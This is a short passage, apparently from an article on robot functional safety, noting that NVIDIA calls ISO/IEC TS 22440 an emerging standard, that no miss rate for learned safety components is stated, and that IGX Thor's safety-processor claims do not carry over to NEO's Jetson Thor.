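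The separation is harder to maintain when the safety function depends on a learned component, such as a network that detects people. NVIDIA describes ISO/IEC TS 22440, which covers functional safety and AI, as an emerging standard. NVIDIA doesn't say what miss rate, if any, that document or the established standards would require of a learned policy or safety critic. NEO uses a different NVIDIA computer, Jetson Thor, so the claims about IGX Thor's safety processor don't automatically apply to it.
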